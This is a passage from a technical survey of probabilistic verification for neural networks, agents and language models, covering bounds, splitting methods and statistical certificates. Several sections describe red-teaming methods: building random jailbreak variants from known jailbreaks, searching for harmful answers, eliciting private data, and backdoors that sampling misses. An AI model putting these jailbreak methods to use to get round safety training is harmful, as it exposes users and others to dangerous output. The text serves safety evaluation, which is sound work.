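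One advantage of exact splitting over sampling is that it shows where the failures are. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) used a splitting tool called ProVe to map the unsafe inputs of trained agents. They found that these inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach.

### From linear bounds to probability bounds

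A program can also bound a probability without counting anything. It first bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input. For a neuron whose total $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the ReLU function satisfies

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A method such as CROWN substitutes these lines for each ReLU and works backwards from the output to the input. The result is a linear function $\underline{f}$ that is never above the network's output $f$, and another, $\overline{f}$, that is never below it. If a positive output is safe, then

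$$\Pr[\underline{f}(x) > 0] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x) > 0] \;\le\; \Pr[\overline{f}(x) > 0].$$

The outer probabilities are easy to compute for Gaussian inputs, because a linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian. If $\underline{f}(x) = a \cdot x + b$ and the input has mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the lower bound is $\Phi\big((a \cdot m + b)/\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\big)$.

For example, let $x$ be drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and let the network be $f(x) = 0.5 - \max(0, x)$. The output is positive when $x < 0.5$, so the true probability of a positive output is 75%. The upper line for the ReLU is $(x+1)/2$, which gives $\underline{f}(x) = -x/2$, and this is positive for half of the inputs. The lower line with $\alpha = 0$ gives $\overline{f}(x) = 0.5$, which is always positive. The first bounds on the probability are therefore 50% and 100%.

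Splitting the input range at $x = 0$ tightens the bounds. If $x \ge 0$, the ReLU is $x$, and the output is positive for $0 \le x < 0.5$, which has probability 25%. If $x < 0$, the ReLU is 0 and the output is always positive, which adds 50%. The network is exactly linear on each half, so the lower and upper bounds on the total probability are both 75%.

### Splitting neurons or splitting inputs

This combination of bounds and splits is called branch and bound. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons, as in the example. Their program checks whether the probability of a safe output is at least some threshold:

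1. It computes a lower and an upper bound for the whole problem.
2. It takes the part with the widest gap between its bounds and picks a neuron in it whose total can have either sign.
3. It divides the part into two cases, one for each sign, and bounds the probability of each.
4. It adds up the bounds over all parts and stops once the total is clearly on one side of the threshold.

In a deep network, the sign of a neuron's total may depend on the input in a complicated way. The program then bounds that total between linear functions too, which widens the gap. One version of BaB-prob avoids this by splitting neurons layer by layer, starting with the first, so that everything before a neuron is exactly linear by the time the program reaches it. The other version chooses neurons by how much they should improve the bounds. The first version did better on fully connected networks and the second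 on convolutional ones, which can have tens of thousands of neurons. Both must eventually finish, but the number of parts can double with every neuron.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the input space into boxes instead. Its program, PV, can also verify statements about several probabilities at once, such as the ratio in the 80% rule for fairness. PV took less than a minute to solve fairness problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. In a study of ACAS Xu's robustness to random changes, it took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

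Wang and Tsiotras compared the two ways of splitting. Each problem is to determine whether the output stays correct with probability at least 95% when Gaussian noise is added to an input. The table gives the share of problems settled within 120 seconds and the average time, using the better version of BaB-prob. PROVEN, an earlier method, computes linear bounds once, without splitting.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | PV, splits inputs | BaB-prob, splits neurons |
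|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% (15 s) | 48% (64 s) |
| Language classifiers | 30 | 35% | 42% (74 s) | 99.8% (1 s) |
| MNIST, ten layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 7% (112 s) | 57% (65 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ten layers of 1,024 neurons | 3,072 | 50% | 43% (68 s) | 100% (7 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, four layers | 3,072 | 3% | 0% (120 s) | 33% (85 s) |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% (112 s) | 57% (57 s) |

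Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them. Halving the range of each input once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but $2^{784}$ for 784. A neuron's weighted sum depends on many inputs, so one split on its sign can replace many boxes. Still, many of the successes on large networks were on easy problems. For CIFAR-100, splitting neurons raised the success rate only from 49% to 57%.

In theory, BaB-prob's bounds hold with certainty, but Wang and Tsiotras found the probabilities of the parts too slow to compute for many inputs, so they estimated them by random sampling. Their results have a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems, but this is a statistical guarantee, and direct sampling can provide the same one with much less computation. If 97% of 11,500 noisy copies of an input get the right label, Hoeffding's bound gives 99.99% confidence that the true share is above 95%.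 Testing that many copies takes a fraction of a second on a GPU. BaB-prob needs exact or rigorously bounded probabilities to offer more than a sampling test.

### Boxes that follow the boundary

The method of Li and colleagues also divides the inputs into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, but it chooses the cuts more carefully. Halving a box wastes effort if the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs runs close to one corner. Their program works as follows:

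1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random points in it.
2. If both safe and unsafe points appear, draw more, and mostly keep those whose outputs are close to the safety limit.
3. Fit a regression tree to the points. This is a flowchart that repeatedly compares one input with a cut-off, so each of its endpoints is a smaller box.
4. Use CROWN to check whether each new box is entirely safe, entirely unsafe or still undecided.

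The method uses samples only to choose where to cut, so the final bounds still hold with certainty. The probability of a box under independent Gaussian noise is a product of one-dimensional probabilities. CROWN needs the network's weights, so Li and colleagues' statement that they use the network as a black box applies only to the sampling.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points between the bounds. For network 3-7, the probability of a safe output is between 92.4% and 99.99%. ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 145 to 747 seconds and left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points, though it ran on a CPU and the new method ran on a GPU. The bounds were much looser for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The method finished in 13 to 34 seconds, but the gaps were 8, 23, 27 and 65 points.

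The gaps are this wide because Li and colleagues stopped their experiments once no single undecided box had a probability above a chosen limit, which was $10^{-5}$ for ACAS Xu. A gap of 7.6 points means that at least 7,600 such boxes remained. They prove that the total probability of the undecided boxes also eventually falls below any chosen limit, but the experiments stopped before it did.

The comparison with branch and bound is weak. The baseline timed out after two hours on all nine networks, but it was a basic version that always halves the longest side of a box. The proposed method's settings were also tuned on network 1-6, one of the nine, and the method got its best result on that network.

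There is also some doubt about which property they checked. Marzari and colleagues say the same ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Li and colleagues call an output unsafe when that action has the lowest score. The two conditions are opposites, so the published rates would be hard to compare even if their input distributions did not differ.

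### Limits on certainty

A proven bound applies to a mathematical network that computes with exact real numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the difference between this network and the deployed one, which uses floating-point arithmetic. Rounding can change the verdict only for inputs whose output is very close to the limit. It should barely affect a failure rate of 5%, but it could matter for one of $10^{-15}$. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* verifies the program that runs the network, which is safer.

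The bounds also assume that the user knows the input distribution exactly. Probability boxes relax this assumption by setting limits on the distribution instead of fixing it. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, note that this approach gives guaranteed but conservative bounds for ReLU networks.

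Other researchers give up some certainty to get tighter bounds. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari uses samples to estimate the range of values inside the network. Narrower ranges make the lines fit better, with almost no extra computation, but the resulting proof is correct only with high probability.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

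Direct sampling fails for very rare events because nearly every sample is uninformative. Multilevel splitting, which dates from the 1950s, also uses how close each sample came to failing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

The method needs a score $s(x)$ that is at least 0 exactly when the network fails. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. A series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ then divides the rare event into more common ones:

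$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\cdot\Pr[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1]\cdots\Pr[s \ge 0 \mid s \ge L_{K-1}].$$

With the usual settings, the program does the following:

1. It draws 10,000 random inputs and sets the first level so that 10% of them reach it.
2. It discards the other 90% and copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
3. It changes each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. This spreads the copies over the inputs that reach the level.
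4. It sets the next level in the same way and continues until the level reaches 0.

Suppose this takes six levels with a conditional probability of 10% each, and 2,500 of the 10,000 inputs in the next round are failures. The estimate is

$$0.1^6 \times 0.25 = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

The random steps require about 60 million runs of the network. If the samples in each round were independent, the standard error would be about 8% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need 700 million runs for the same precision. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. For a rate of $2.5 \times 10^{-13}$, splitting needs six more levels and about 120 million runs in total, while direct sampling needs hundreds of trillions.

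Webb and colleagues tested the method on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verifiers had shown that 172 of the properties can fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each, while direct sampling missed the 8 rarest even with 10 billion samples and about 3 minutes per property. On their largest network, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, an estimate for one image took 5 to 15 minutes, and the estimates agreed with direct sampling where failures were common enough to check.

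They also followed an MNIST network through training that provably protects against small changes, in this case up to 0.1 per pixel. The failure rate under random changes of up to 0.2 also fell, but under changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 epochs. The verifier used in the training ran out of memory on the two larger ranges, so these trends were visible only in the estimates.

### What multilevel splitting does not guarantee

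An estimate above zero proves that the network can fail, because the program has found an example. An estimate of zero does not prove that the network never fails, because the program returns 0 once its running estimate falls below a chosen limit. It needs this limit so that it can stop when no failures exist.

Webb and colleagues also give no confidence interval. Their estimate is provably correct on average if the program can sample perfectly from the inputs above each level. But the copies are not independent, because they start from the same few survivors and take a limited number of steps.

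This matters most when the score does not rise gradually near the failing inputs. Suppose the score climbs slowly to a harmless peak of −1 in one part of the input space, and jumps from −5 to 1 in a tiny region elsewhere. All the samples move towards the peak as the levels rise, and the program returns 0. A backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature would be an extreme case of such a region.

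*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) later supplied part of the missing guarantee, using a variant that replaces one sample at a time. The program keeps $N$ samples and, at each step, replaces the lowest-scoring one with a new one that must score higher. If it has found no failure after $m$ steps, it certifies that the failure rate is below a limit $p_c$.

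Let $q_k$ be the probability that a random input scores above the sample removed at step $k$. If each new sample is independent of the others, $-\ln q_k$ is the sum of $k$ independent exponential variables, each with mean $1/N$. This distribution is exact and the same for every network, so one calculation gives the $m$ that keeps the chance of a wrong certificate below $\alpha$. With $N = 2$, $p_c = 10^{-10}$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, it takes 64 steps. If each step uses 40 runs of the network, the total is about 2,600 runs, whereas direct testing would need 46 billion runs with no failures.

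These savings assume that the samples are independent, but in practice the program creates each new sample by copying a surviving one and changing it in small random steps. With $N = 2$, there is only one survivor to copy. Tit and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit of infinitely many steps, but they used 40 steps for ACAS Xu and 20 for ImageNet.

Their ACAS Xu results suggest that this is too few. Out of 225 combinations of network and property, the program certified 9 that the exact version of ERAN had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these cases to $p_c$, which was $10^{-50}$, not being low enough. But each input consists of five 32-bit numbers, which have only about $10^{48}$ combinations, so a region that improbable would usually be smaller than a single input. More likely, the samples never reached the failures. All ten runs gave the same verdicts, so repeating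 the test does not reveal the problem.

The method scales well. On ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier with about 25 million parameters, it used an average of 1,160 to 1,540 runs per image and took 26 to 34 seconds. It certified a failure rate below $10^{-15}$ for 81% of the images under noise of up to 0.02 per pixel, and for 59% under noise of up to 0.06. Even if 1,540 direct tests found no failures, they would only rule out rates above 0.3%.

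*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset, later extended the method to use the slope of the network's output, which can guide samples towards failures. The extension requires access to the network's weights, which the original method did not need.

### Comparing the methods

The table includes direct random testing, as in PROVERO, for comparison. "Scores" means the user can see the number the network assigns to each label, not only the chosen label.

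| Method | Access needed | Input distribution | Guarantee | Largest network with a known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct testing | Labels | Any, given a way to sample it | Correct verdict with a chosen probability | 50 million hidden units |
| CountingProVe | Weights | Uniform over a box | Interval with 98.4% confidence | 300 hidden neurons, 5 inputs |
| PV | Weights | Known, with computable box probabilities | Certain bounds | 10,240 hidden neurons (43% of problems settled) |
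| BaB-prob | Weights | Known, Gaussian in the tests | Certain in theory, over 99.99% confidence in most tests | 10,240 hidden neurons |
| Probabilistic hulls | Weights | Gaussian | Certain bounds | 300 hidden neurons, 5 inputs |
| Multilevel splitting | Scores | Known density | None, unless it finds a failure | 2 million parameters |
| Splitting one sample at a time | Scores | Gaussian, or a transformation of it | Chosen error rate, if new samples are independent | 25 million parameters |

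For failure rates above about one in a million, direct testing is usually the best choice because it needs the least access to the network and its guarantee has the fewest conditions. For rarer failures, the choice depends on the number of inputs the network takes. With about five inputs, PV or probabilistic hulls can give bounds that hold with certainty, although the published upper and lower bounds are still several percentage points apart.

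For a network with thousands of inputs, the only rigorous way to show a failure rate below one in a billion without a huge number of tests is to prove that nearly the whole region is safe. Linear bounds can do this only when the noise is small. Direct testing would require 4.6 billion tests without a failure for 99% confidence. The large image classifier in the PROVERO study takes 70.9 milliseconds per test, so this would take about ten years on one GPU.

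## Can agents and language models be checked this way?

Random testing works for agents and language models if the tester treats a whole run, such as a drive or a conversation, as one sample. The formulas for the number of tests stay the same, but the tester must also specify where the randomness comes from. For an agent, the simulator provides it. The source is much harder to specify for a language model because there is no agreed definition of a typical prompt.

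### From one decision to a whole run

An agent chooses an action, its environment responds partly at random, and the agent chooses again. Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. An MDP doesn't assign probabilities to the actions themselves, so the probability of a crash, for example, also depends on how the agent chooses them. When a trained network picks one action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process in which the current state fixes the probabilities of the next one. A tester can then sample runs from it.

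Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, introduced this combination of a network, an MDP and statistical model checking. They tested it on Racetrack, a simplified driving problem in which a car has to cross a grid without hitting a wall. At each step, the network can raise or lower the car's horizontal and vertical speed by one or leave them alone, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so 20% of actions have no effect. One run works as follows:

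1. The simulator places the car on a square with a speed of 0.
2. The network receives 15 numbers that describe the car's position, its speed, and its distances to the walls and the goal. It picks an action.
3. The simulator decides at random whether the action takes effect, then moves the car.
4. The last two steps repeat until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has taken 10,000 steps.

The tester estimates the probability that the car eventually crashes and the probability that it reaches the goal without crashing. These may not add up to 1, because the car can also drive in circles. The program estimates each probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and repeats this for every starting square to map where the network is unsafe.

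### What the maps revealed

In a longer study, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), Gros, Hermanns and colleagues examined networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on three tracks. The crash probability was mostly below 10% on one track, but above 50% for large parts of the map on the other two.

The maps also revealed problems that did not show up in the average reward, which engineers usually use to track training. The network is rewarded for reaching the goal and penalized for crashing. On one track, the average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, but the network at 90,000 rounds reached the goal less than 25% of the time from an area near the start. An average over many starting squares can rise while a few of them get much worse. On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started training from the starting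 line found the lower route first and never learned to drive the upper one.

In a stress test where half of all actions failed, the network matched the best possible driver only near the goal. This comparison showed how much of the risk came from the network and how much from the road. Gros and colleagues could compute the best possible result because the MDP was small enough for exact model checking, which examines every state instead of sampling runs.

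Sampling scales better. The number of runs needed per square barely increased with the size of the track, even though the largest track had almost 150 million states. The network's reliability mattered more. Half-trained networks were the slowest to check, because a success rate near 50% takes the most runs to estimate. By the normal approximation, a margin of one percentage point takes about 9,600 runs if the car succeeds half the time and about 1,800 if it succeeds 95% of the time.

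These savings require a program that stops early when nearly all the results are alike, and Budde and colleagues found that many such stopping rules are unsound. The 95% confidence also applies to each square separately, so up to five in every 100 squares could be off by more than one percentage point. Neither problem casts doubt on the main findings, which involve much larger differences.

The method's main limitation is that it needs an exact, executable description of the environment, as *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) points out. The guarantee covers only the simulated road, so a real road that is slippery half the time instead of a fifth of the time would need a new test. The network in these experiments also received its position and speed directly, and Gros and colleagues left networks that use camera images to future work.

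### Unrolling a language model into a Markov chain

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This process is already a Markov chain, in which each state is the text so far.

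*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) builds this chain explicitly for a given prompt and computes the probability that the output has a given property. The full chain is far too large to build, so the program stops following a branch when the next token has a probability below 0.5%, when the whole path has a probability below 1 in 10,000, or when the output reaches 20 tokens. It records the probability of the branches it abandons.

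Suppose a model plans how to manufacture a part. It starts with "cast" with probability 95% and with "grind" with probability 4.7%, and the remaining 0.3% is spread over unlikely tokens. After "cast", it completes a valid plan with "drill" 98% of the time, and the other 2% is again spread over unlikely tokens. Every plan that starts with "grind" has its steps in the wrong order. The program finds:

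- 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% for plans in the right order
- 4.7% for plans in the wrong order
- 0.3% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2% for abandoned branches

Nobody knows what the abandoned branches would have produced. If all of them are bad, the probability of a correctly ordered plan is 93.1%, and if all are good, it is 95.3%. In general, for a property $\varphi$ of complete outputs,

$$P_{\text{kept}}(\varphi) \;\le\; P(\varphi) \;\le\; P_{\text{kept}}(\varphi) + P(\text{abandoned}).$$

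These bounds have no failure probability, because the program computes them from the model's own probabilities instead of from samples.

### What the bounds prove in practice

Spieker and colleagues applied the method to a small model that plans manufacturing steps for 7,840 possible parts. Its developers had trained eight versions on different shares of the parts. A valid plan has one shaping step, then any secondary steps, then any finishing steps. The table shows six versions. Accuracy is the share of test parts for which the model gives the reference plan when it always picks the most likely token.

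| Share of parts used in training | Accuracy | Average probability of the complete plans found | Test parts with at least 90% proven in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 12.8% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 62.9% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 84.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 90.7% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 94.9% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 97.4% | 100% |

From 10% onwards, none of the plans that the program followed to the end had its steps in the wrong order. For the 15% version, the average probability of a correctly ordered plan is therefore between 90.7% and 100%. The last column rises because the program leaves less probability unexplored as training improves, so the rise doesn't show that the earlier versions break the rule. Spieker and colleagues nevertheless use this column to judge when the model is ready to use, with 30% as the smallest training share that passes.

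Plain sampling could answer the question. If 111 random plans for a part are all in order, the probability of a correctly ordered plan for that part is above 90%, with 95% confidence across all 5,488 test parts of the 15% version at once. This would take about 609,000 short plans from a very small model. Unrolling is more useful for finding specific failures. For the version trained on 1% of the parts, the program found the most likely plan with steps in the wrong order, which began with a grinding step and had a probability of 0.35%.

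The second experiment used a model with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas as text. The program found at least one chemically valid molecule for 90 of the 200 prompts. Across these 90 prompts, complete outputs had an average total probability of 24.8%, and valid molecules 8.4%. Spieker and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the probability of complete outputs goes to invalid molecules. This is true of the outputs the program followed to the end, but the other 75.2% is mostly unexplored, so the true average for valid molecules could be anywhere from 8.4% to 83.6%. Building and checking each chain took almost nine minutes on average, whereas 1,000 random outputs would be enough to estimate a prompt's rate of valid molecules to within about four percentage points.

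Longer outputs make the bounds looser. Suppose a program discards 0.15% of the remaining probability at each token. After 17 tokens it has lost 2.5%, about the same as for the best manufacturing model. After 1,000 tokens, the length of a detailed answer, it has lost 78%. The loss would be even greater for ordinary prose, which has many more plausible continuations at each step than a manufacturing plan does.

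### Proving that a bad answer is possible

A partial chain can still prove that a model sometimes gives a harmful answer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for harmful answers to a fixed prompt and add up their probabilities. The true probability of harm is at least this sum, however the program chooses where to search.

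Their program looks first at partial answers that are both likely and similar to harmful ones. To measure similarity, it averages the network's internal activity over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and uses the difference between the averages as a direction. A separate check, such as a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier, determines whether a partial answer is already harmful. If it is, the program adds that answer's probability to the total and stops extending it.

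In one test, they asked a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters for the ingredients of an explosive. At a standard setting, the program proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least $4 \times 10^{-7}$ after generating 1,000 tokens. Random sampling with the same number of tokens found no harmful answers, so it gave a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 5.2%. That upper limit implies that sampling produced only about 70 answers, which gave it little chance of finding a harmful one. But if the true probability were close to the proven minimum, sampling would need over two million answers on average to find one.

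The printed algorithm has a mistake that could make the bound too high. In its last phase, it repeatedly picks and extends the most promising partial answer, but it never removes answers it has already counted. It could therefore pick the same answer again, add one more token and count nearly the same probability twice. The printed version would also run forever once an answer reached the maximum length, so the program that produced the results presumably does remove finished answers.

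The bound also depends on the check for harm. Nazeri and colleagues assume that once an answer is flagged as harmful, it stays harmful whatever text follows. This holds for a list of forbidden words, but such a list also flags a refusal that mentions one of the words. A classifier might break the assumption by flagging the first half of an answer but accepting the whole. Because the method gives only a lower bound, it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

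### How a prompt distribution becomes a certificate

To make a claim about many prompts, a tester first needs a way to draw them at random. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, did this for bias. They started with pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's gender or race, and put random text in front of them. One of their distributions uses jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. To produce one certificate:

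1. The program takes a well-known jailbreak, inserts randomly chosen instructions from other jailbreaks, and replaces a few tokens at random.
2. It puts the resulting text in front of both prompts in the pair and collects the model's two answers.
3. A detector decides whether the answers show bias.
4. After 50 independent repetitions, the program computes the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of unbiased answers.

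For example, if 45 of the 50 pairs of answers are unbiased, the certificate is 78% to 97%. The next table shows results for models from 2023 and 2024 on 250 pairs of prompts about people's professions. The last column gives the average lower and upper limits of the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased, plain prompts | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Certified range, random mixtures of jailbreaks |
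|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

The original jailbreak almost never worked on GPT-4, but random variations of it sometimes did, so testing a distribution of prompts can be more informative than testing a single prompt. Refusals count as unbiased, so a high score doesn't mean that a model gives useful answers.

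With 50 samples, no model can get a lower limit above 93%, even if every answer is unbiased. Proving a rate of at least 99% with the same type of interval would take 368 samples, all unbiased. Pooling the 12,500 samples from the 250 certificates would have given a more precise average. Hoeffding's bound puts the average rate across the 250 pairs within 1.2 percentage points of the observed average, compared with a range of 16 points for GPT-4.

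A larger sample would not correct the detector's mistakes. The certificate bounds how often the detector finds no bias, but the detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, so its rate may differ from the rate at which people would find no bias by more than the width of the interval.

### Certificates for knowledge, conversations and driving

Other certificates use the same interval with different prompts. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) draws questions from a knowledge graph, a network in which each link is a fact connecting two things. A path from a film to its director to a city could become "Where was the director of this film born?" The program then adds distracting text and replaces names with synonyms. The certificate bounds the probability that the model answers correctly.

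Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify conversations. They link harmful questions that have similar meanings, and a random walk along these links produces a series of related questions. For the worst model, they proved that the probability of a catastrophic answer was at least 70% under one of their distributions of conversations. These conversations were designed to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such an answer.

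In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) created a programming language for describing such distributions. It is meant to replace the separate programs behind earlier certificates, which are hard to adapt to new properties, with one general way to specify and certify a model's behaviour. It also draws every prompt independently from the same distribution, as the confidence interval requires. They used it to test a model that answers questions about driving scenes, and for right turns in the rain, the model's answers were incorrect or unsafe at least 90% of the time. In another test, they found with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under adversarial prompts.

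Small samples are enough to prove that a model often fails, but proving that it rarely fails takes many more samples and much more computing time. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies randomized smoothing to text, with a million samples for each of 50 prompts. The full set of tests took about two weeks on eight GPUs.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. A test of 10,000 random queries has a 99% chance of finding no dangerous answers, but a billion queries would produce about 1,000. By the rule of three, a test that finds none shows only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 in a billion queries.

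Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how to estimate such rates in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared two approaches on small language models, where they could check the answers by brute force. One is importance sampling, which deliberately draws prompts that are more likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for this. If $D$ is the real distribution of prompts and $Q$ is the one the tester uses, the failure rate is

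$$p = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} D(x) = \sum_{x\ \text{fails}} Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)},$$

so each failure drawn from $Q$ counts as $D(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure. For example, a model might fail only on prompts that contain a certain rare word, which appears in one prompt in a million. If the tester puts the word in 10% of prompts, 1,000 prompts produce about 100 failures. Each counts as $10^{-5}$ of a failure, so the estimate is $100 \times 10^{-5}/1{,}000 = 10^{-6}$, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need 100 million prompts for the same precision.

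Importance sampling assumes that $Q$ covers every important way to fail. If another rare word also causes failures and the tester's search misses it, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing will reveal the error. Multilevel splitting has the same weakness.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary prompts and calculates how often those values would be extreme enough to produce the rare output. This doesn't require finding a failure, but it assumes the fitted distribution remains accurate far beyond the data. Importance sampling was more accurate in their tests, and both approaches did better than plain sampling.

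In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues instead forecast the worst prompts that a model will receive. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model produces the bad behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific text, they can calculate this probability directly from the model's token probabilities, even if it is far too small to observe. They then extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

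As a simplified example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the bad behaviour with probability $10^{-12}$, and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-9}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 12 to 9. If it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it reaches 1.6 at a billion prompts, and the worst prompt would produce the bad behaviour 2.5% of the time. If the exponent at 1,000 prompts had been 9.6 instead of 9, the same calculation would give 0.3%. Small errors in the test data therefore have large effects on a distant forecast.

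Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, but going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million. The forecast also assumes that the worst prompts in use are more extreme versions of those in the test, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the sample.

Nazeri and colleagues object that neither paper guarantees the accuracy of its estimates. They make the same criticism of a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues, which uses an unsafe version of the model to generate harmful answers more often and then corrects for the difference.

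### Dependent runs, changing models and unusual prompts

Every sampling guarantee in this section assumes independent runs. Suppose a tester picks 100 topics at random and writes 100 prompts about each, and failures on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the estimated failure rate is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ times as large as for independent prompts, so the 10,000 results estimate the rate about as precisely as 917 independent ones would. The messages in one conversation depend on one another, which is why Wang and colleagues count a whole conversation as one sample. Agents that share a memory or exchange messages may not produce independent runs, even if the tester starts each agent separately.

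A certificate also applies only to the exact system that the tester ran, including its settings. Temperature, for example, controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers to one prompt at a temperature of 0.7, but four at 1.0. Updates can matter even more, because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If an update makes each token of a 500-token answer just 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely.

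The hardest assumption to check is that test prompts resemble real ones. A company can sample its past queries, but people change how they use a model, and a new product brings new users. Attackers also don't draw prompts at random. If a random variation of a jailbreak works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries 20 independent variations has a 64% chance that at least one works.
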